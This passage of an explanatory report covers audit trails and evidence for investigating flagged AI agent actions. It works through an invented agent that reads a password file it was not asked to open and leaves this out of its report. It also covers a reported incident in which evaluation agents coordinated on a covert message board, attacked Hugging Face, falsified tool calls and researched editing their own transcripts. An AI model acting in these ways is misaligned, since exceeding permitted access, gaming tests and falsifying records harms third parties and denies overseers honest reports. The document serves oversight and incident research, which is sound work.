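# Audit trails and secure evidence storage for AI safety monitoring

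## What is an audit trail for AI monitoring, and what is it for?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets someone else check later what happened and who decided what. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states in its glossary entry *audit trail* that the record must contain enough information for a reader to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result.

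AI companies need audit trails because many of their systems now change code, move data and make purchases as well as answer questions. These systems often work through many steps with nobody watching each one. The companies rely on software to monitor them instead, and when that software flags something as dangerous, a person has to find out what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats auditability as a principle for such systems because long chains of actions may be hard to reconstruct afterwards. Under that principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify a system's decisions and actions both while it runs and after it finishes.

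### One agent and one file of passwords

For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to find out why a nightly data import has stopped working. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, gives it the developer's instruction, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Each command, together with its result, is a tool call. The model also writes out its reasoning before and between tool calls, and this text is called its chain of thought.

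The agent reads the import program and finds an error message about a refused login. It then notes in its chain of thought that the right password may be in a neighbouring folder. Its next tool call opens a file there that holds the passwords for all the firm's databases. The developer had not asked for this. The fault turns out to be a wrong database address. The agent corrects it and the import works again. In its closing message, the agent reports the new address but does not mention the file.

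The transcript records this run in order: the instruction, the chain of thought if the company keeps it, the tool calls with their results, and the closing message. Terms vary, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, also calls a transcript a "trace" or "trajectory" and a harness a "scaffold".

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an AI system's activity and scores it for signs of danger. Here the monitor gives a high score to the tool call that opened the password file. The call becomes a flagged event, meaning activity that a monitor or a person has marked for review. Nobody knows yet whether it matters. The agent may have been clumsily looking for a login, or it may have collected passwords for some other use.

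### From capture to disclosure

The event then passes through six stages. The first, capture, ends before anyone knows that there is an event. The harness usually writes the transcript during the run, and Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that later reconstruction cannot add fields that nobody recorded. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to log the inputs and outputs of the harness as well as those of the model. If the harness had cut the error message short before passing it on, the model's inputs and outputs alone would make the agent look careless.

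A monitor can flag a tool call before it runs, just after, or much later. Nian and colleagues describe a program called Aegis that intercepts every tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. A monitor that reads finished transcripts can only report calls that have already run. The delay can last days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, peaked between July 11 and 13, 2026, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19.

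Preservation means exempting the relevant records from routine deletion and protecting them from changes. For the password file, these include the transcript, the harness settings, the monitor's score and a record of the folder's permissions. The permissions need to be recorded quickly because an administrator may well tighten them within the hour, erasing the evidence of what they were. Since flags can come late, the firm must also keep records of unflagged activity for some time, or they may already be deleted when a flag arrives.

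In review, people work out what happened and why. They would first want to know whether the agent used the passwords or sent them anywhere. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent, such as a standing instruction that fails to mention credentials. Contextual factors come from the setting, and one of their examples is an agent with more access than its task needs. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handles the task, such as misreading what the user wanted, though they do not claim that agents think as people do. The chain of thought helps here, but they also caution that the reasoning a model writes down is not always the reasoning that produced its actions.

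The firm then decides whether to close the case, change the passwords, narrow the agent's access or suspend it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording this stage as carefully as the technical ones: when someone detected the problem, who first assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what they undertook to do next. Without those entries, an outsider could see that the agent opened the file but not whether anyone at the firm took the problem seriously.

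Disclosure, the last stage, determines who outside the review learns of the event and in how much detail. Ezell and colleagues suggest including a redacted log in the incident report and giving fuller logs to investigators who ask for them.

### Logs, audit trails and evidence

Ordinary engineering logs predate AI agents and are kept for the people who repair a system, who may sample, shorten or overwrite them when storage runs low. The log entry for the password file might be a single line with a time, the words "file read" and a success code. Nian and colleagues describe the same defect in a database query, where the log records that the agent made the call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

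An audit trail adds the details a later checker needs: which file was involved, who gave the instruction, what permission applied, and what people did about it. Ojewale and colleagues argue that approvals and waivers belong in the trail with the technical entries, not in scattered emails. Their design follows a model from training data to deployment. Nian and colleagues object that such a design leaves out the tool calls, retries and handovers that make up an agent's run. A checker would need both kinds of entry in the invented case. The transcript shows the agent opening the file, but only the deployment record shows which version of the model was running and who gave it access to that folder.

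For example, suppose the firm's policy allows an agent to open a file of passwords only after the user has approved. In the scheme of Nian and colleagues, checking the record against this rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or be inconclusive. If the record's format has no field for approvals, the check is always inconclusive, no matter how many events are logged.

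Evidence is the part of a trail that someone puts forward to support a claim, together with whatever others need to test it. NIST defines *audit log* both as a chronological record of system activities and as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents software for packaging agent runs, argues that the traces agent tools now produce do not qualify as evidence. The paper interprets the main regulations and standards as presupposing something that an independent party can check, and an operator's own log does not meet that condition by itself.

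Even when the evidence is sound, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues state. In the invented run, the agent opened the password file shortly before the import recovered, so a hasty reader of the transcript could conclude that the passwords fixed it.

### Who uses the record

The reviewer on duty uses the audit trail first and has minutes to decide whether to stop the agent. The reviewer needs the flagged call, its result and a little context, and a transcript of several hundred pages would get in the way. An internal investigator then takes over and has days to answer wider questions, such as whether other agents opened the same file last month. The investigator needs full transcripts, version histories and a way to search across runs.

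An outside investigator also has to depend on the company for material. After the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises from sets of transcripts that the company supplied. The news site The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. One argument for outside investigation is that developers have the best information about their own systems but poor incentives to share what they find, as Ezell and colleagues observe.

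A regulator uses the record to check whether a company met its duties, and can compare records across companies, which no single developer can do. Ezell and colleagues caution that the bodies with legal access to these records may lack the technical skill to use them. A court has to decide between parties who disagree, so it will ask where the record came from, who has held it since and whether anyone could have changed it.

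The last user is a person whom the monitor has wrongly flagged. In the invented case, this could be the developer, if the firm suspects that she told the agent to collect the passwords. An intact transcript clears her by showing her original instruction. Such cases will be common wherever companies monitor at scale. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, Aegis stopped all 48 of the testers' attacks and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless tool calls, or 1.2 percent. The sample is small and consists of routine operations such as file reads and database queries, but at the same rate, a company whose agents make a million harmless calls a day would have 12,000 false alarms to sort through.

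These users should get different views of the same record, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes. Developers see details of runs and errors, while auditors see policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. A person affected by an action sees only that action, the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and the remedy.

### Four properties of a good record

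The first requirement is completeness: the record must include every action that bears on the question, with enough detail to reconstruct it. Missing steps can reverse the meaning of those that remain. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first draft. If the record omits the block, a retry that may have been an attempt to evade the check looks like an ordinary message.

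A complete record can still be false from the moment the harness writes it. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. The coding agent's closing message has a milder form of this fault, since it is accurate about the address but doesn't mention the file. To find out what happened, a reader has to compare the agent's account with a separate record, such as the file server's list of who opened what.

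Integrity in storage means that nobody has changed or removed entries since capture, or at least that a checker could detect it if they had. Designers have given this property much attention, and cryptography supports it well. But integrity in storage cannot make up for a failure at capture, because a digital signature on a false entry proves only that the entry has not changed since it was signed.

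Controlled access covers who may open the record, for what purpose, and whether each access is itself logged. The invented case shows why this belongs with the other three. The recorded tool call includes its result, so the transcript now contains every password in the file, and anyone who can read the transcript can read them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for records that are tamper-evident enough for audit and "minimal enough for privacy". These aims conflict, since each detail that helps an investigator also makes a leak worse. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a firm could use records meant for checking AI systems to watch its workers and users.

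### Who might damage a record

Crashes and full disks can destroy records, but a design for storing evidence must also account for people and systems with a reason to interfere. Four of these matter here, and they can access different parts of the record.

- An intruder who has broken into the company's network may delete the entries that show the break-in. The usual target is the stored log.
- An employee may want to hide a mistake or a misuse. The administrator who gave the coding agent access to the password folder has a motive to alter the permission history, and may have the technical rights to do so without breaking in anywhere.
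- The company itself controls the harness, the storage and the deletion schedule. It can rewrite a log from start to finish, but it seldom needs to, because recording little, deleting early or handing over a favourable selection does similar damage and may break no rule.
- The monitored system may be able to reach its own record. An agent that can run commands on the machine where the harness writes the transcript could alter that file, or make one command look like another as the harness records it.

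There is already a real example of the last of these. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. It also found small-scale falsifications in some of the transcripts it examined.

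## What must the record contain?

The contents of a record should depend on which explanations an investigator will later have to tell apart. The coding agent may have opened the password file because its developer trained it badly, because an administrator gave it too much access, or because it misread the task. Each explanation requires different evidence and a different fix. Ezell and colleagues organise their framework around this link between explanations and evidence. They borrow the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the immediate error back to working conditions, supervision and the practices of the whole organisation.

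They divide each of their three groups of causes further. System factors cover the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the harness and the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model). In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began raising claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Someone reading one of those conversations would have seen the odd reply but not its cause. Contextual factors cover the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. The four kinds of cognitive error are mistakes in noticing something, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already exists, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave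 out error handling.

Ezell and colleagues then match each kind of information to the causes it can reveal. User prompts, web pages and tool details can reveal only contextual factors, while harness logs and the developer's change logs can reveal only system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can reveal causes in all three groups, as can timestamps and identifiers. Investigators therefore learn almost everything they can about cognitive errors from what the model wrote and did.

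The researchers based these pairings on their own judgement and tried them on a single case. EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the office assistant reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could name likely causes in all three groups but could not choose between them. Copilot may have treated the hidden commands as the user's own, or it may have identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To find out, the researchers would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. The case shows that public information is not enough, but it doesn't show that the fuller record would have been. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

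### What to keep and what to report

Ezell and colleagues want developers to store each component's inputs and outputs, along with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the component's identity. They also want developers to log changes to the training data, learning methods and harness for each new model version.

The developer should keep separate records for tools, covering what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this never appears in the transcript. For example, if an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

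The incident report can be shorter. It would contain a redacted log, the exact model and system version, a description of the tools and their versions, and links to public documentation. If these settings are not sensitive, it would also give the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the seed, the number that starts the random choices. For web pages that may change, the researchers suggest linking to archived copies from the time of the incident.

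### Decisions made by people

A transcript cannot show why a particular model was running. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later, and the bank has to establish which version was live, which prompt template it used and who approved the rollout.

One audit-trail design collects two streams of events. Software logs technical events, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation, a deployment, a changed setting or a triggered guardrail. People enter three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers that permit a departure from normal controls, and attestations, which are signed-off statements such as "the evaluation is complete". The record of each decision includes its owner, the reasons, the models or deployments it covers and any conditions.

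The architecture has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software send events in a common format. Every event has an identifier, a time, a system, an actor, a type, details, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The store layer adds a hash that links each event to the previous one, so auditors can detect later changes. In the use layer, an auditor filters by identifier to see one deployment's history in order and check whether an approval came before the change it was meant to authorise.

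Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source Python library as a proof of concept. It attaches to a training script with a few lines of code, records requests to a running model, and provides a command-line form for approvals and waivers. For each request it stores the response time, hashes of the request and the response, and at most a short preview. The bank could use these records to learn which version answered the customer, but it would need another log to learn what the chatbot said. The library is good evidence that firms can add such a trail with little effort. The researchers leave it to later studies to test whether auditors can solve real cases with it.

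### A draft format for agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's actions step by step. The August 2026 version has twelve mandatory fields. Five identify the record, the session, the agent, the agent's software version and the preceding record. The other seven give the time, the action's type, details and outcome, how strongly the agent's identity has been verified, a hash of the preceding record, and the phase, meaning whether the record was written before, during or after the action.

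This version adds a phase field because a "denied" entry written after an action has finished is no evidence that the denial stopped anything. Sharif therefore requires refusals and referrals to a human to be logged before the action would have run. For systems that European law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent needs two records, one for the authorisation and one for the result.

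The format is an internet draft, not an adopted standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts the text. Its tracker listed the March version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission outside any publication stream. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

Sharif's draft has two weaknesses for a safety investigation. It requires the agent's software version but makes the identity of the underlying model optional, so an operator could replace the model without changing any mandatory field. It also bars raw inputs and outputs from the records to protect privacy and uses hashes instead, so operators who want the raw data have to keep it in a separate system. In the invented case, the record would contain the agent's call to its file reader and a hash of the file's name. An investigator who suspected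 a particular file could hash its name and compare. An investigator with neither a suspicion nor the separate store could not tell from the record which file the agent had opened.

### Eight fields and their questions

Together, the three proposals suggest eight fields that an investigation of a flagged event needs, though none of them was written for that narrower purpose.

| Field | Question it answers | Place in Sharif's draft |
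|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version of its weights | Which model acted, and which other runs used it? | Optional |
| System prompt | Did the standing instructions allow, forbid or ignore the action? | No field of its own |
| Full context | What had the agent read before it acted? | Optional hash of the input |
| Tool call and result | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Tool name, with hashes of the rest |
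| Time of each action | What came first, and could anyone have stepped in? | Mandatory |
| Identity and permissions | For whom did the agent act, and who gave it access? | Agent's identity mandatory, means of authorisation optional |
| Parent and child agents | Who set the task, and who received the results? | Separate record for each delegation |
| Safeguards on or off | Was a control missing, inactive or defeated? | Refusals only |

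The model's full context at a given step can differ from the transcript so far. In a long run, the harness may drop or summarise earlier text to fit the model's context limit, so an agent at step 200 may no longer have the warning it received at step 3. To avoid storing much of the same text at every step, a harness can store each piece once and record which pieces the model received at each step.

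Timestamps matter most when several agents run at once, because investigators need them to line up separate transcripts. The graphs of agent activity in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) use reconstructed times that may be slightly wrong. The record should also give separate times for each call and its result, since a person could have intervened only between the two or earlier.

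Agents often work through a shared account, so the record needs to identify the person behind the request as well as the account. A request is also hard to trace to its source when one agent hands work to another. If a parent agent asks a child agent for "a working login" and the child opens the password file, the child's transcript shows an agent following instructions, and the parent's shows no file access. For this reason, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a second individual draft at the IETF, would link the original intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution. Such links only cover delegation through official channels. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face handed each other tasks on an unsanctioned message board.

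A waiver of the kind Ojewale and colleagues describe shows when someone had permission to switch off a safeguard. Only the run's own record can show whether the safeguard was off when the action occurred.

### The monitor's own trail

A monitor's score is also a decision that someone may need to check. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a session ends, the system reads the agent's tool use and reasoning. It assigns each case a category and a severity within 30 minutes and alerts staff.

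To check such a result later, an investigator needs the monitor's version and instructions, its exact input text, the score, its stated reasons and the threshold in force. The threshold is easy to forget because it sits in a settings file. If a dangerous call scored 0.78 and the threshold was 0.80 that week, the monitor gave the call a high score, but the threshold kept the case from a reviewer. If the score was 0.05, the monitor failed to detect the danger. The two cases need different remedies, and a log that contains only alerts cannot distinguish them.

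The exact text the monitor received matters because the agent writes part of it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for OpenAI's post *How we monitor internal coding agents* warns that an agent might try to slip instructions to its monitor. An investigator can look for such an attempt only if the record preserves that exact text.

The trail should also name the human reviewer, or at least the role, and state what the reviewer opened, what they decided and why. It should record when the alert arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided. A reviewer who closes a 200-page case after nine seconds has probably not read it. A case that waited two days in a queue suggests a shortage of staff. Sharif's draft has optional fields for a human override and a risk score but none for a monitor's version or threshold, so a company would have to add those two.

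### Activity that nobody flagged

A company that keeps only flagged events can work out how often its monitor raises false alarms but not how often the monitor misses something, because the missed cases are among the records the company has deleted.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs. The monitor flags 200, and reviewers confirm that 50 of them were dangerous. Reviewers then read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find one more dangerous run. At that rate, there would be about 500 dangerous runs among all the unflagged ones, and the monitor would have caught roughly one dangerous run in eleven. This estimate is very rough, because finding one dangerous run in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with anywhere from about a dozen to nearly 2,800 missed runs. The company could narrow the range by reading a larger sample or, if it has kept the monitor's scores, by reading more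 of the runs that scored just below the threshold.

According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and none reached the highest level. AI News also reports that the monitor consistently did better than employees' reports of suspicious behaviour. That comparison is useful, but it covers only cases that an employee or the monitor noticed, and any case that both missed would still be among the unflagged runs.

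A company can also use old records to run a better monitor over past activity, or to search for a pattern it has only just learned to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related practice in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. AISI studies transcripts from many tasks as well as the final scores, and has found problems that would otherwise have undermined its claims about what models can do.

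### One complete record

The table below gives a full record of the moment the invented coding agent opened the password file. The last two entries come later than the rest, so the company should append them as linked records and leave the original entry unchanged.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Run 4471, step 12, after step 11 |
| Time (UTC) | 14 September 2026; call at 09:14:07.322, result at 09:14:07.329 |
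| Model | Coder 3.2, weights of 2 September; temperature 0.7; seed 88123 |
| Harness | Version 5.8; passed on all text in full |
| System prompt | Version 17, full text attached; no mention of credentials |
| Request | From developer D-208: "Find out why the nightly data import has stopped working" |
| Context | Full text of the system prompt, the request and steps 1 to 11. Step 9 includes a comment in the import program: "logins are in the shared folder" |
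| Chain of thought | "The server refused the login. The right password may be in the neighbouring folder." |
| Tool call | Read the file shared/passwords.txt |
| Result | Success, 38 lines; text in a restricted store because it contains passwords |
| Identity | Account "import-agent", acting for D-208 |
| Permissions | Read access to the shared folder, from administrator A-031 on 3 June; no approval for this call |
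| Parent and child agents | None |
| Safeguards | Monitor on. Approval check for password files off since 11 September, under a waiver that expired on 12 September |
| Monitor | Version 2.4, instructions 9; read the whole run with its chain of thought; score 0.91, threshold 0.80; reason: "opened passwords that the request did not mention"; alert at 09:41:50 |
| Review | R-12 opened the alert at 09:58:12 and read steps 9 to 20 and the file server's access list. Decision at 10:21:40: no sign that the agent used the passwords; change them all; refer the case to an investigator |

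The chain of thought mentions a neighbouring folder but not how the agent came to think of it. The context includes a comment pointing to that folder, which an earlier programmer probably left for colleagues. Without the context, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had followed an innocent pointer, searched for passwords on its own initiative, or obeyed a line planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues would class the first and third as contextual factors and the second as a cognitive error.

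If the record omitted the permissions, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had bypassed an access control or used access that an administrator had granted. If the administrator had since restricted access to the folder, the investigator might even wrongly conclude that the agent had bypassed a control.

The safeguards entry contains the most useful fact in the record. The approval check should have stopped this call, but it was off because nobody had turned it back on when the waiver expired. Without this entry, an investigator would see only that a password file had passed the check. The firm might then spend weeks changing the check to recognise password files, when the fault was in how the firm handled waivers.

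### Running the agent again

A company that plans to rerun an agent when a question arises must still keep most of the record. Ezell and colleagues expect investigators to reconstruct some incidents, which they say requires the complete inputs and the same model version, settings and runtime environment.

Even then, the systems around the agent will have changed. By the afternoon, the import has the correct address, the passwords are new and the folder is closed, so a second agent would not get the refused login that led the first one to start searching. If other agents contributed to what happened, an investigator would have to recreate all of them and have them act at the same moments. Letting an agent repeat a harmful action on live systems is also dangerous.

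Chance is another obstacle, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, and small differences early in a run can lead to different actions later. Suppose the agent opens the password file in 2 percent of runs from the same starting point. An investigator who runs it 50 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing this happen (0.98^50), and might wrongly clear the agent. Seeing the agent open the file in a rerun also doesn't prove that it did so in the original run.

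Re-running the agent is a good way to test what caused its behavior, which no log can do alone. An investigator can remove the comment from the import program, run the agent a few hundred times in a sealed copy of the system and see whether it still goes to the password file. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to have both the complete transcripts or environments and the ability to run the models involved.

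### Whether to keep the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the most disputed entry in the record. It is valuable mainly because it may reveal a purpose that the actions leave unclear. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping tests. After the Hugging Face attack, METR used about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought to show how agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and had joined it anyway. A log of commands would have shown the attack without showing that the agents recognised this.

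This text can be unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning, which is a reason to check it against the tool calls rather than discard it. A more troubling finding in the OpenAI study is that when developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, some learned to hide the reasoning and went on cheating. The harm came from training on the text. Storing it does not cause this harm as long as the developer keeps the text, and the monitor's scores of it, out of training.

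Privacy and trade secrets matter more. An agent's reasoning can repeat anything it has read, including passwords and medical details, and Sharif would store at most an optional hash of that reasoning. The hash can confirm that someone else's copy of the text is genuine, but it is useless if nobody kept a copy. Developers also regard the raw reasoning as valuable property. METR put more than 100 raw excerpts in its private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators could still read all the reasoning in the transcripts they received, so keeping it from the public need not prevent an investigation.

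On balance, the case for keeping the text is stronger, because nobody can recover it once it is gone. Companies can address much of the privacy objection by storing it separately from the rest of the transcript and restricting access more tightly. Investigators should still give it limited weight. In the invented run, the note about the neighbouring folder fits an agent that was only looking for a login, but an agent collecting passwords could have written the same sentence. The tool calls after step 12 are better evidence of what the agent did with the passwords.

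## What did the records show and miss when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment without open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

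Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. On July 8, some began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, which became an unsanctioned message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

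The agents reached the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed, and moved deeper into the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20.

OpenAI had transcripts of these runs, including the chain of thought. The incident is therefore a test of whether such records help a company stop its agents in time, and whether outsiders can later use them to establish what happened.

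### Four signals

OpenAI's staff and tools noticed signs of trouble on four occasions.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
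| July 5 | An outage led staff to signs of an administrator-level break-in to the software store | OpenAI replaced the store and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | The security tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts tied to the store | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The staff who answered the June 27 alert established that agents in an evaluation were using the software store as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised letting the run continue, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Eight days later, other evidence pointed to the same store, but OpenAI concedes that the message board and its significance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The company closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations, and the agents had a new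 message board within a day.

OpenAI already had the knowledge it needed on June 27, but that knowledge did not inform the decision to restart on July 7. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it recorded the June 27 assessment in the way Ojewale and colleagues recommend. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert of July 19 came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during the attack. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Linking OpenAI's agents to the attack took records from both companies. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced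 two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the internet name of OpenAI's software store.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The agents had discussed the attack openly in their chains of thought, but OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research runs. OpenAI claims that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

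### The outside investigation

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

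The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked to include the last question.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified some 63,000 ordinary messages and about 6,000 files, of which it could decode about 4,500. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. The investigators could follow a plan from one agent to the next by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

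These sources showed that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. Many press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Only the agents' reasoning and messages could reveal the actual motive. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the flag for any task within hours of finding each other. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

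OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's figures are partly consistent with this description. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 percent mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. An AI model assigned these motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels closely. METR also found the two motives hard to separate in many cases, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

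### Two selections of transcripts

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for known signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or the flaws the agents had exploited. The investigators received about 80 transcripts at first and some 200 more before the end of their first visit, about 285 in total. This is a reasonable way for a security team to search because it leads to the runs that did the damage, but it can miss agents that supplied tools or assigned tasks without accessing Hugging Face themselves.

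The investigators used the message board to check how much of the relevant activity the 285 transcripts contained. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out pieces of files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for some authors the search missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

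METR had already asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI said that assembling it would take substantial additional time and preferred to proceed with what the investigators had. METR agreed on the condition that it could describe the gap in its report, which it did in its August 7 draft. OpenAI then used a simpler rule to prepare a larger set for a third visit in mid-August. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the location of the message board. The search found 1,196 transcripts (1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol), some of which had been in the earlier set.

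The new transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage of a joint project, was the name of an agent that directed much of the work. The investigators had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and now found that it usually did. After the second visit, they still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls, so if METR had published after two visits, its report would have left out one of its most important findings about the records.

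### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing capacity available. It later retrieved exact times for 20 actions at METR's request, so at least some of this information existed elsewhere in its systems.

METR therefore estimated the times itself. Agents sometimes learned the time while they worked, for example from a website's reply, often through internet access they should not have had. METR used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, METR would place step 50 at 10:05.

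METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the estimates are least accurate where known times are sparse. METR's estimates were within a few minutes of the 20 exact times from OpenAI.

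That accuracy is enough to follow an attack that grew over hours, but not always to establish which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the agent whose announcement spread the practice did. METR could not tell whether the other agents had ignored these earlier successes or whether its own times were wrong.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, because the agent's sandbox occasionally reset to an earlier state and the transcript lost the steps in between. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after they reached the message board. The agents also lost these steps from their working memory, and one noted in its chain of thought seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts end early. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators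 of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR suspects that an outside process ended these runs but could not establish what it was.

### A late copy of the message board

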